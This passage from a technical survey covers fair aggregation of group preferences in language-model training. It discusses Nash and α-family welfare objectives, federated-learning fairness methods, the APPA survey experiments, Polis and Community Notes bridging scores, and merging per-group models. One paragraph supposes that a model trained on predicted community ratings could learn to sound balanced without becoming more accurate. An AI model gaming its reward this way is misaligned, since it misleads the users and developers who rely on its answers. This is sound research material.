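| Q | 0.33, 0.67 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 3.67 | Q |
| R | 0.47, 0.53 | 4.73 | 4.40 | 3.73 | P |

A developer who fully retrained the policy after each change of multipliers would swing between P and R and never reach Q. Small steps avoid this because a policy that gives P and R half the time each is worth (6.5, 2.25), and the multipliers at those values favour Q.

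The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank policies identically, but they have different gradients, so a developer who switches between them without adjusting the KL coefficient $\beta$ will end up with a different policy. At values of (9, 1), the multipliers on the two groups' gradients are 0.17 and 1.5 for the geometric mean and 0.056 and 0.5 for the sum of logarithms. The first pair is three times as large, which has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third.

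### The training loop

A simple version of the loop repeats three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, score them with every group's reward model, and use the averages to update a running estimate of each group's value.
2. Compute each group's multiplier from its estimated value.
3. Score each response by the multiplied sum of its group rewards, and take one small reinforcement learning step with the usual KL penalty.

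This costs little more than training on a fixed weighted sum, because the reward models have to score the responses anyway.

A developer can skip the first two steps by applying the welfare function to each response separately, which is the ex post version of the objective. Zhu and colleagues did this in GTALIGN with their two scores, one for the user and one for the model. They report 7.2% higher welfare than their baselines on the kinds of task used in training. Answer quality makes up half of the user's score and 40% of the model's, so the two parties' interests mostly coincide. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would work for groups that disagree over which answer is better.

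### How the loop fails

The multiplier has the group's value in its denominator, so it becomes very large when the value is near zero. Under Nash welfare, a group with a value of 0.01 counts 100 times as much as one with a value of 1. The logarithm is undefined for negative values. If a developer uses the formula anyway, the Nash multiplier turns negative and training pushes the policy away from what the group wants. At α = 2 the multiplier stays positive, but among groups with negative values it wrongly gives less weight to those that are worse off. A group at −0.5 gets a multiplier of 4, while a group at −2 gets 0.25.

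Negative values are common because a reward fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment with floors, for instance, both scores were negative throughout. Measuring each group's gain over the reference model doesn't solve the problem, because every gain is zero when training starts.

Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, deal with small and negative values by replacing the logarithm with a straight line below a threshold $\epsilon$:

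$$\log_{[\epsilon]}(v)=\begin{cases}\log v & v\ge\epsilon,\\ \log\epsilon+\dfrac{v-\epsilon}{\epsilon} & v<\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

The line has the same slope as the logarithm at $\epsilon$, so the multiplier rises smoothly to $1/\epsilon$ and stays there. With $\epsilon=0.2$ it never exceeds 5. However, the objective is utilitarian among the groups below the threshold, so a group at −3 counts no more than one at 0.1.

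Adding a constant to every reward also keeps the values positive but, as shown earlier, works like lowering α. In the loop, the constant has this effect only through the multipliers, because the third step depends only on differences between responses.

Noise is a problem even when the values are safely positive. If a group's true value is 0.1 and the estimate is typically off by 0.05, its Nash multiplier will often range from 6.7 to 20. Errors in the group's reward model add to this sampling noise.

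If the developer computes the multiplier from a single minibatch, the small sample of responses used for one step, the gradient is wrong on average. This happens because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. Suppose a group's reward is 0.1 on half the prompts and 1.9 on the other half, so its value is 1 and the logarithm of its value is 0. The average logarithm is −0.83 with minibatches of one response and −0.42 with minibatches of two, and it approaches 0 only as the minibatch grows. A minibatch of one gives the prompts with reward 0.1 a multiplier of 10 and the others 0.53, so training maximises ex post Nash welfare even though the developer intended the ex ante version. Larger minibatches give an objective between the two, so the choice of batch size unintentionally changes the fairness objective.

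The running estimate in the first step reduces both problems. If each new estimate is 80% the old one and 20% the latest minibatch average, the estimate has about a ninth of the variance of a single minibatch average. The estimate also lags behind the policy, which is another reason to take small steps.

### Precedents in federated learning

Researchers in federated learning faced these problems earlier. Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. In the standard method, federated averaging, a server sends the model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data. The model can perform poorly for some clients.

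Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, start from the observation that the mix of clients in training may differ from the mix of people who later use the model. In their example, 70% of the people with an expensive phone are technical users, whereas 95% of those with another phone are not. If the training data come mostly from the expensive phone, the model will suit the wrong population. Their method minimises the loss on the worst possible mixture of clients:

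$$\min_h\max_\lambda\sum_k\lambda_k\,\mathcal L_k(h).$$

Group robust preference optimization later applied this objective to preference data. Mohri and colleagues treat the objective as a game in which one player adjusts the model to lower the loss and the other shifts weight towards the clients with the highest loss.

They also prove that pooled training can have a higher worst-client loss than agnostic training, no matter how much data there is. In the proof, one client's label is always 1 and another's is 1 half the time. Pooled training predicts 1 with a probability of 75%, so the first client's loss is 0.29 and the second's is 0.84. Agnostic training predicts 1 with a probability of 50%, so both losses are 0.69. The example also shows the weakness of worst-group loss discussed earlier, because agnostic training raises the first client's loss by 0.41 to lower the second's by 0.14, even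 though the second client's labels are random.

Clients with little data are another risk, because the method may put most of the weight on a poorly estimated loss. Mohri and colleagues therefore penalize weights that are far from the clients' shares of the data, and suggest grouping clients into clusters when there are many.

q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), the loss-based objective of Li and colleagues described earlier, is a milder alternative. It gives client $k$'s gradient a multiplier of $p_kF_k^q$, where $F_k$ is the client's loss and $p_k$ its fixed weight. On a dataset of vehicle sensor readings, setting $q=5$ raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% of clients from 43.0% to 69.9%, with the average almost unchanged (87.3% and 87.7%) and the best-served 10% falling from 95.7% to 94.0%.

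Li and colleagues also compared their method, q-FFL, with the agnostic one on the measure the agnostic method targets, performance for the worst-served client. In a test on classifying images of clothing, they treated shirts, pullovers and T-shirts as three clients. Accuracy on shirts, the worst-served class, was 66.0% with ordinary averaging, 71.4% with the agnostic method and 74.7% with q-FFL. The agnostic result varied by about four points between runs, so q-FFL's advantage over it is uncertain. The comparison still shows that an objective aimed at the worst-served client doesn't automatically produce the best result for that client.

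q-FFL borrows the α family's form, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, it uses the range α = −q, replaces utilities with losses, and leaves out the Nash case. Setting $q=-1$ would not supply it. It would minimise the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which prefers losses of 1/3 and 2/3 to losses of 1/2 each, because the first pair has the smaller product. They instead define a client's utility as $M-F_k$, where $M$ is a constant larger than the losses, and maximise the weighted sum of its logarithm. Their method, PropFair, gives each client a multiplier of $p_k/(M-F_k)$.

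The name refers to proportional fairness, a standard from network engineering. A solution is proportionally fair if no alternative would raise people's utilities on average, measured in percentage terms. Policy Q meets this standard. Moving to P would raise the first group's value by 50% and lower the second's by 67%, and moving to R would lower the first's by 33% and raise the second's by 17%. Any proportionally fair solution also maximises Nash welfare.

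Zhang and colleagues tested this on image classification with 10 clients. Models trained with four other methods were between 1.3% and 13.0% less accurate than PropFair's, averaging the percentage change for each client. On a harder version of the task, they started from PropFair's model and continued training with each of the other methods. By the same measure, three made accuracy worse and the agnostic method improved it by 0.05%, so PropFair's model was close to proportionally fair but not exactly so. In these experiments, too, the agnostic method sometimes failed to achieve the best accuracy for the worst-served clients.

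*Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022) instead minimises the average loss while keeping every demographic group's loss below a cap $\zeta$. The cap corresponds to the floors discussed in the previous section. A group can be spread across many clients. Each group has a multiplier that rises while its loss exceeds the cap and falls otherwise, and the sum of the multipliers has a set limit. If every group's loss stays below the cap, the multipliers shrink towards zero and training concentrates on the average loss.

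Hu and colleagues prefer capping each group's loss to making all losses equal. Suppose one group's loss is 0.2 and another's is 0.6, and the second group's loss can't go below 0.5 because its outcomes are hard to predict. Equal losses would require raising the first group's loss to at least 0.5, which helps nobody. A cap of 0.55 only requires lowering the second group's loss by 0.05, which is possible. Minimax training is the special case with a cap of zero and no weight on the average loss. They criticise it because no imperfect model can meet a cap of zero, so the cap guarantees nothing.

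The table compares the multipliers when two equally weighted clients have losses of 0.5 and 2.

| Method | Multiplier | Second client's multiplier relative to the first's |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | $p_k$ | 1 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | $p_kF_k$ | 4 |
| q-FFL, $q=2$ | $p_kF_k^2$ | 16 |
| PropFair, $M=10$ | $p_k/(M-F_k)$ | 1.2 |
| PropFair, $M=3$ | $p_k/(M-F_k)$ | 2.5 |
| PropFair, $M=2.1$ | $p_k/(M-F_k)$ | 16 |
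| Agnostic | rises for the highest loss | no fixed ratio |
| Bounded group loss | rises while the loss is above the cap | depends on the cap |

### What carries over to groups of people

The training procedure stays almost the same. Zhang and colleagues average the loss over a minibatch before taking the logarithm, because the reverse order would multiply the variance by the size of the minibatch. The logarithm still biases each step, and they don't recover the usual convergence rate for training on random minibatches. Li and colleagues found that the safe step size depends on $q$, so they tune it only at $q=0$ and calculate it for other values of $q$ from a bound on the objective's curvature. A developer who raises α needs to correct the step size in a similar way, particularly for groups with low values.

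The fairness arguments carry over less well. A loss is zero for a perfect prediction, but a reward fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. Zhang and colleagues have to choose $M$ to convert losses into utilities, and the table shows that this choice can matter as much as the choice of $q$. Like the agnostic method, q-FFL puts extra weight on losses that no model could lower.

Clients also differ from constituencies because, in most of these experiments, the clients had different inputs but would have agreed on the right outputs. Everyone would label a photograph of a shirt as a shirt, for example. A larger model or more training could therefore satisfy all the clients, but two groups that rank the same two responses in opposite orders are in conflict however capable the model is. Li and colleagues' finding that accuracy became more even with almost no loss in the average is therefore weak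 evidence about how much fairness lowers the average when people disagree.

### A comparison on survey questions

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) applied these ideas to language models. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, treating each country as a group. The model gave one answer for all countries, either a probability for each option or a ranking of the options. Each country's reward measured how closely that answer matched the country's opinions, as predicted by a small separate model trained on its survey data. A server then combined the rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive combination that favoured countries with low past rewards.

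The differences were small. The table shows results for the ranking task, where training and scoring both used the Borda score. This version of the score gives credit for each option in the right position, and more credit for higher positions.

| Trained on | Average score across countries | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
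| Adaptive combination | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive method had the best average, but training on the plain average gave the worst-off country a slightly better score, and training on the minimum came last on both measures. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive method's lowest country score, but its table gives 0.61 as the average. Some results for the probability task are also hard to interpret because two of the rewards are distances, where lower is better, so the paper's formula for the minimum would select the country that the answer suits best.

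### Adaptive weights in APPA

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) developed their adaptive method further in *APPA*. They trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B on the international questions and on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions that they divided by demographic group. They rescaled the distances into scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for closer matches, so the minimum is now the score of the worst-served group.

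The method keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward, made up of 80% the old value and 20% the new one. It then sets the adversarial weights to

$$\lambda_g=\frac{e^{-h_g/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{-h_k/0.1}}.$$

If two groups have running averages of 0.75 and 0.85, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. These weights equal the gradient of the Kolm family, the alternative to the α family described earlier, at $a=-10$. APPA is therefore close to training on an intermediate welfare function of the group averages, and it avoids the problem with values near zero because the Kolm family doesn't divide by them.

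It isn't exactly that objective, because of how it combines the rewards for each answer:

$$\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\lambda_g r_g}\Big).$$

With many groups, every $\lambda_g$ is small, and this is nearly proportional to the weighted sum $\sum_g\lambda_g r_g$. With two groups, the exponential partly works against the method's purpose. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer gives the groups rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the better-served group's gradient counts 1.5 times as much as the other's. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the method typically gives badly served groups extra weight but is not guaranteed to. When the groups' rewards are already nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

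The next table gives results on held-out questions for the probability task. Each cell shows the average score across groups, followed by the lowest group's score. The two datasets use different measures of similarity, so scores aren't comparable between them.

| Data and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
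| International, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| International, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| American, Gemma-2-2B | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| American, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |

APPA had the highest score for the worst-served group in all five rows. Training on the minimum gave that group a lower score than training on the average in three rows, though the difference was less than 0.005 in two of those three.

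There were exceptions on the American data, where the Qwen model's average score was higher after training on the minimum (0.823) than with APPA (0.780). In the ranking task on the same data, training on the minimum gave the worst-served group slightly higher scores than APPA for both Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230). The abstract's claim of up to 28% better worst-group alignment than averaging comes from the ranking task on international data, where Gemma's lowest country score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. On the probability task, the same comparison gives a gain of about 4%.

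The tables give no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance. The models that predict each group's opinions supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, and Srewa and colleagues treat those predictions as each group's true opinions. If the predictions for a country are wrong, the trained model can score well without matching what people there think.

### Why training on the minimum can hurt the worst-served group

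Training on the lowest reward produced a worse lowest score than another method, probably mainly because training and testing calculate the minimum differently. In training, the method takes the lowest reward on each question separately. In testing, the researchers average each group's scores over all questions and then take the lowest average.

The two can disagree, as in the earlier example where model S favours one group on political prompts and the other on coding prompts, while model T compromises on every prompt. The lowest reward on each prompt is 2 under S and 4.5 under T, so training on the per-prompt minimum selects T, although both groups have a higher average reward under S. APPA calculates its weights from averages over many questions, which is closer to what the test measures.

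The minimum is also sensitive to errors in the rewards. Suppose an answer suits eight groups equally well, with a true reward of 0.8, and each group's predicted reward has an independent error of about 0.05. The lowest of the eight predictions will average about 0.73, and it will come from whichever group's reward is underestimated most. Training on the minimum would then raise a different group's reward from one question to the next, because of these errors rather than because the model serves that group worst. Averaging each group's rewards over many questions cancels most of the errors, unless the predictions for a group are consistently too high or too low.

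Srewa and colleagues offer another explanation, that training on the minimum discards information from every group but one. Groups often agree about part of an answer. If seven countries' rewards show that a certain option is too popular in the model's answer, training on the average uses this information from all seven, while training on the minimum uses one country's reward at a time. With limited training, the minimum may do worse than the average even for the group it is meant to protect. The same explanation would fit the agnostic method's results on shirts.

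These experiments therefore don't show that maximin on group values is a poor objective. MaxMin-RLHF first estimates each group's average, then trains for the group with the lowest average, but neither survey study included that procedure. Including it would show how much of APPA's advantage comes from averaging over questions before comparing groups, and how much from spreading the weight across groups. Neither study trained on Nash welfare, although scores between 0 and 1, where 0 is the worst possible match, would give it a natural zero that ordinary reward models lack.

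## Rewarding answers that opposing groups both approve

A bridging objective rewards a response when groups that usually disagree both approve of it. The objectives described so far combine rewards, whose zero and unit are partly arbitrary. Bridging objectives mostly count approvals instead, which are yes-or-no judgments. The idea comes from online platforms for public debate and fact-checking, and researchers have since built related methods for language model output.

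### Multiplying approval rates

Polis is a platform where people post short comments on a policy question and vote on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, report that local and national governments have used it in their decisions. The software sorts participants into opinion groups by clustering their votes, then scores each comment by how well every group likes it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as

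$$\text{score}(x)=\prod_g\frac{A_g(x)+1}{N_g(x)+2},$$

where $N_g$ is the number of votes from group $g$ and $A_g$ the number that agree. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to 1/2 when a group hasn't voted and keep a few early votes from counting too much. Suppose one group casts 80 votes and another casts 20.

| Comment | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
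| X | 78 agree (0.96) | 2 agree (0.14) | 80% | 0.13 |
| Y | 56 agree (0.70) | 14 agree (0.68) | 70% | 0.47 |

A majority vote favours X, while the Polis score favours Y by a wide margin.

If we treat a group's approval rate as its value, the product of these rates ranks comments in the same order as Nash welfare with equal group weights. Approval rates also avoid the main difficulty with Nash welfare in preference training, because they have a meaningful zero, at which nobody approves. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare Polis with Remesh, a platform that uses a maximin rule, scoring a comment by its lowest approval rate across groups. They use generalised means of approval rates, where $p=1$ gives overall approval and $p=-\infty$ gives the Remesh score.

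Equal weights have an odd effect when groups differ in size. In an example from Blair and colleagues, the groups make up 70% and 30% of the population, and 60% of all people approve of a comment. If both groups approve at the same rate, the product of their approval rates is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 43% of the larger group does, the product is 0.43, so Polis ranks the second case higher. Nash welfare weighted by population ranks the first case higher, by 0.60 to 0.55.

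Like the Borda count, approval rates ignore how much people care. Suppose everyone in both groups finds one answer barely acceptable, with a reward 0.1 above the point at which they would approve. Another answer is 5 points above that point for 90% of each group and 0.1 below it for the rest. The first answer wins by 1 to 0.81 when the two groups' approval rates are multiplied, although the second answer's average reward, measured from the approval point, is about 45 times as high. Ignoring intensity does prevent people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

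### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on the social network X. Contributors write notes about misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described its scoring method under the programme's earlier name. The method doesn't sort raters into groups. It gives each rater $u$ and each note $n$ a position on a viewpoint scale and predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

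$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $f_u f_n$ is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. The note's score is $i_n$, the support that viewpoint doesn't explain. The fit minimises squared errors plus a penalty on large terms. This penalty is five times heavier on $i_n$ (0.15) than on the viewpoint factors (0.03), so support that viewpoint can explain goes into the viewpoint term. X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

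Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, point out that, once the raters' positions are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The slope is $f_n$ and the height at the midpoint gives $i_n$. Suppose 90 raters sit at +0.5 and 10 at −0.5, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.17 for all of them. Counting the penalties once per rating gives:

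| Note | Helpful at +0.5 | Helpful at −0.5 | Overall | $f_n$ | $i_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.32 | No |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.23 | 0.47 | Yes |

Note B gets a small viewpoint factor even though the two sides agree about it, because the heavier penalty on $i_n$ moves some of the note's support into the viewpoint term.

This score is less like Nash welfare than the Polis product is. For raters at opposite positions, $f_u f_n$ cancels, so $i_n$ reflects an equally weighted average of the two sides. With equal numbers of raters on both sides, a note that 100% of one side and 60% of the other find helpful gets the same $i_n$ as one that 80% of each side find helpful. X has added rules that limit lopsided notes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists a requirement that $f_n$ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and Selvam and colleagues describe a minimum of four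 helpful ratings from each side.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes that the method selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Democrats found the selected notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes selected by baseline methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the results probably overstate how well the chosen one works. In a second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and new notes, the reduction was 26%.

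The same model works on other kinds of votes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used it on agreement votes to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support.

### Consensus statements from language models

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind asked groups of four or five people in the UK to write down their opinions on political questions. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, wrote 16 candidate consensus statements from those opinions. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function combined the predictions to pick one. The method treated each person as a separate group and used predicted agreement scores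 instead of approvals.

Groups preferred the fine-tuned model's statements, chosen with a utilitarian welfare function, to those of the same model without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. Participants preferred their favourite generated statement to the best opinion written by another member 65% of the time, though members had not written those opinions to find consensus. On questions that had split the group, 41% of rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

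Bakker and colleagues then compared utilitarian, Nash and maximin selection in a separate experiment. No rule reliably outscored the others on its own measure. The only clear difference was that the utilitarian choice left the least satisfied member happier than the maximin choice did, the opposite of what maximin aims for. The researchers suggest that utilitarian selection already helps dissenters, so the three rules tend to favour similar statements. The reward scale may also have contributed. This reward model, too, learned from comparisons, which leave constants undetermined, and those constants can change the maximin choice but not the utilitarian one.

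A later DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, collects participants' critiques and uses a voting procedure to choose among complete statements. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this considers fairness only after the model has written the options, which gives the model control over the agenda. Their method applies a welfare function as the model writes each token (a word or part of a word). To represent each participant, they prompt an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with that person's opinion, and they use the probability it gives a token to measure how well the token suits that person. A search keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step, judging each by the participant it suits least.

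Blair and Larson tested this on three topics from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured how surprising each finished statement was to the stand-in for the worst-served participant, where lower is better. The search scored 2.87, picking the best of four ordinary samples scored 6.35, and the Habermas Machine's original statements scored 15.69. But the search optimises the same measure that the test uses, and a different model wrote the original statements. The stand-ins' probabilities also had what Blair and Larson call a somewhat low correlation with people's ratings. The results show that the search works, but they give little evidence about whether people would agree more with its statements.

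When a random choice of statement is acceptable, Blair and Larson choose the lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare. This lottery is in the *core*, so a coalition with 40% of the participants, for example, couldn't use 40% of the probability to make one of its members better off and none worse off. They checked this only on a toy problem with 81 possible statements. The guarantee also applies only before the draw, so the statement drawn may still please very few people.

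Bridging scores can serve as training rewards too. In 2025 Li, De and colleagues, some of them from the Community Notes team, proposed training note-writing models with predicted community ratings as the reward. Selvam and colleagues found that a small network could predict a note's $i_n$ and $f_n$ from its text with moderate accuracy, so such a reward is feasible. But their network didn't read the post or open the note's links. A model trained on a predictor like this could learn to sound balanced without becoming more accurate, so developers would still need ratings from real people to check it.

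### Vague answers and unpopular truths

A text can win every group's approval by taking no position. Blair and Larson warn that choosing each token to suit the worst-served participant, without looking ahead, can favour uninformative words. They look several tokens ahead so that a contentious opening can be followed by a suitable qualification.

A randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues shows a different kind of loss. Two of three participants thought speed limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The generated statement supported the current limits, with stricter enforcement near schools and more public education about the effects of speed. It was specific, but it left out the third person's main demand.

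Evidence from fact-checking goes against the charge that rewarding approval from opposing groups produces bland answers. The notes that Wojcik and colleagues' method selected changed more minds than the notes with the highest raw approval.

Requiring approval from opposing groups can suppress true but divisive statements. As *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains, X hides notes that score below the threshold, so an accurate note that one side resents can stay hidden. In January 2025, 88% of the 1.85 million notes in X's data had neither a "helpful" nor a "not helpful" label, though many of them may have had too few ratings. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted missing some good notes because they thought showing bad ones was worse.

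That reasoning suits notes better than chat assistants. A post can go without a note, but an assistant asked about vaccine safety has to give some answer. If one group dislikes the accurate answer, a bridging reward favours hedging. A developer could reward accuracy separately and use bridging only for questions of value, but someone would then have to decide which questions are factual, and the groups may disagree about that too.

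### Which divide counts

The Community Notes scale has a single dimension, which usually corresponds to the political left and right. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second dimension hardly improved predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. Selvam and colleagues add that extra dimensions might capture writing style or humour, in which case the method would reward notes for bridging differences that don't matter. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X now also runs separate models for particular topics and groups of raters, each with one viewpoint dimension.

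One dimension can hide a small group whose members are spread along it. Suppose 950 people divide evenly into two camps, and 80% of each camp approves of a comment. Another 50 people, half of them near each camp, reject it. If the clustering merges them into the camps, approval is 76% in each and the Polis product is 0.58. If it recognises them as a third group, their smoothed approval rate is 1/52 and the product falls to about 0.01. The clustering therefore determines whether these 50 people have almost no influence or a veto. The Computational Democracy Project intends the score to let a small united group block a comment, and acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

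Blair and colleagues score a comment across many splits of the participants instead of one. Each comment in the set splits participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and the comment being assessed gets its average score across these splits. In one version, the score adds up how often each pair of the comment's approvers disagree about other comments. In tests on French election data and Polis conversations, their scores changed much less than the Polis score when votes were missing. The scores still depend on which comments are included, because a set mostly about taxes produces splits mostly about taxes.

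### Raters who imitate the other side

Bridging makes crude vote-stuffing less effective, because extra support from one side adds little. But a rater's position on the Community Notes scale depends entirely on their past ratings. Selvam and colleagues showed in simulations on X's data that a coordinated group could build rating histories that resemble opposing viewpoints, then all support the same note. Among notes with scores below the median, up to 10.7% could pass the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If all the note's raters are on one side, a low rating from someone further out on that side tilts the fitted line and can raise it at the midpoint.

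Their analysis covers only the core model. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that rate alike. As part of this work, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X had requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. The paper doesn't report how often anyone has tried such manipulation. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company.

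A developer that trains a model on bridging rewards could recruit raters whose group membership it has verified, as Remesh does when it fixes the groups in advance. This would make it harder for raters to pose as members of another group, but they could still vote against answers they find acceptable to pull the model towards their own side.

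## Combining rewards before training or models after it

Most of the training methods described so far produce one policy for one choice of weights or welfare function. If the developer later decides to give a group more weight, or to use Nash welfare instead of the average, it has to train again. A developer can avoid this by combining the groups' preferences at a later stage, for example by training a model for each group and blending the finished models. Changes then take little compute, but the developer can optimize for fewer welfare objectives.

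### Five places to combine groups

| Where | Procedure | If the weights change | If a group joins | Objectives within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Fit one reward model to everyone's weighted choices, then train one policy | Refit the reward model and retrain the policy | Collect its comparisons, then do the same | A weighted vote, which generally differs from a weighted sum of rewards |
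| Reward | Fit a reward model per group, combine the scores, train one policy | Retrain the policy | Fit one more reward model and retrain the policy | All, ex ante or ex post |
| Model parameters | Train a model per group and average their parameters | Average again | Train one more model | Weighted sums, approximately |
| Output probabilities | Train a model per group and multiply their probabilities | Change the exponents | Train one more model and run it for every answer | Weighted sums, and other ex ante objectives after a search for the right weights |
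| Generation | Score one frozen model's possible answers for each group | Change the scoring | Add one more reward model | Many, but only among answers the model would plausibly give |

To compare ten values of α for four groups, a developer who combines rewards needs four reward models and ten trained policies. Mixing output probabilities instead requires four trained policies and ten searches for weights, and each search takes much less compute than a training run. But the developer then has to run four models for every answer.

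### Multiplying output probabilities

Suppose each group has its own policy $\pi_g$, trained on that group's reward with the same reference model and the same KL coefficient $\beta$. By the exact solution given earlier, $\pi_g$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_g/\beta)$. The best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\sum_g w_g r_g/\beta)$. Because the weights add up to 1, we can split $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the factors $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{w_g}$, which gives

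$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_g\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_g(x,y)/\beta}\Big)^{w_g}\;\propto\;\prod_g \pi_g(y\mid x)^{w_g}.$$

The best policy for the weighted sum is therefore a weighted product of the groups' own policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The arbitrary constant in each group's reward cancels in the rescaling. Direct preference optimization can produce the group policies without reward models. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) credits this use of the formula to MOD, a decoding method that Shi and colleagues published in 2024.

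For example, suppose one group's model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and another group's model gives them with probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the product gives B 40% of the time and A and C 30% each. Picking one of the two models at random for each answer would give B only 25% of the time. Multiplying favours responses that are reasonably likely under both models.

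The formula applies to whole responses, but language models write one token at a time. The practical method multiplies the models' probabilities for the next token and rescales at every step, which can give a different result. Suppose both models begin with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" they agree on the rest of the answer. After "No" there are two possible continuations, and each model strongly prefers a different one, by 98% to 2%. With the exact product, the answer begins with "No" only 22% of the time, because the models' disagreement makes both of the "No" answers unlikely. With the token-by-token method, it begins with "No" half the time, because the method doesn't account for what comes later.

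Output mixing can also reach other ex ante objectives. At the best policy for Nash welfare, for instance, the objective acts like a weighted sum with the multipliers $m_g$ from the previous discussion of gradients, so the best policy is again a product:

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_g m_g}\prod_g\pi_g^{\,m_g}.$$

The multipliers depend on the group values under the best policy, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Ex post objectives have no such formula, because they score each response with a non-linear function of the groups' rewards.

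### Averaging model parameters

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines model parameters after training. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same model for each reward, then takes a weighted average of the copies, parameter by parameter. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the copies, and the developer can change the weights in the average without further training. Personalized soups, introduced by Jang and colleagues the same year, merges parameters in a similar way to suit individual users.

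Averaging models' parameters only approximates the weighted product of their output probabilities, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving one response over another are the product of two parameters, which both start at 1. Training for one group changes them to (3, 1) and training for another changes them to (1, 3), so both models have log-odds of 3. Their equally weighted product also has log-odds of 3, but averaging the parameters gives (2, 2) and log-odds of 4. With smaller changes, to (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), averaging the parameters gives log-odds of 1.1025, close to the 1.1 of both models. Averaging is exact for each token if training changes only the last layer, because the scores for the next token are linear in that layer's parameters.

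In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) object that combining models linearly has no theoretical justification. This objection is fair when training has moved the models far from their common starting point, but overstated when it has barely moved them.

### Finding maximin weights after training

Wang and colleagues' Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO) starts with one trained model per group and looks for weights that serve the worst-off group. It begins with equal weights and draws 40 responses to a prompt from the reference model, which are enough to estimate how likely the current mixture's responses are under each group's model. MPO then raises the weight of any group whose model would rarely give those responses, and repeats. The final policy is the weighted product of the groups' models, and combining them requires no reinforcement learning.

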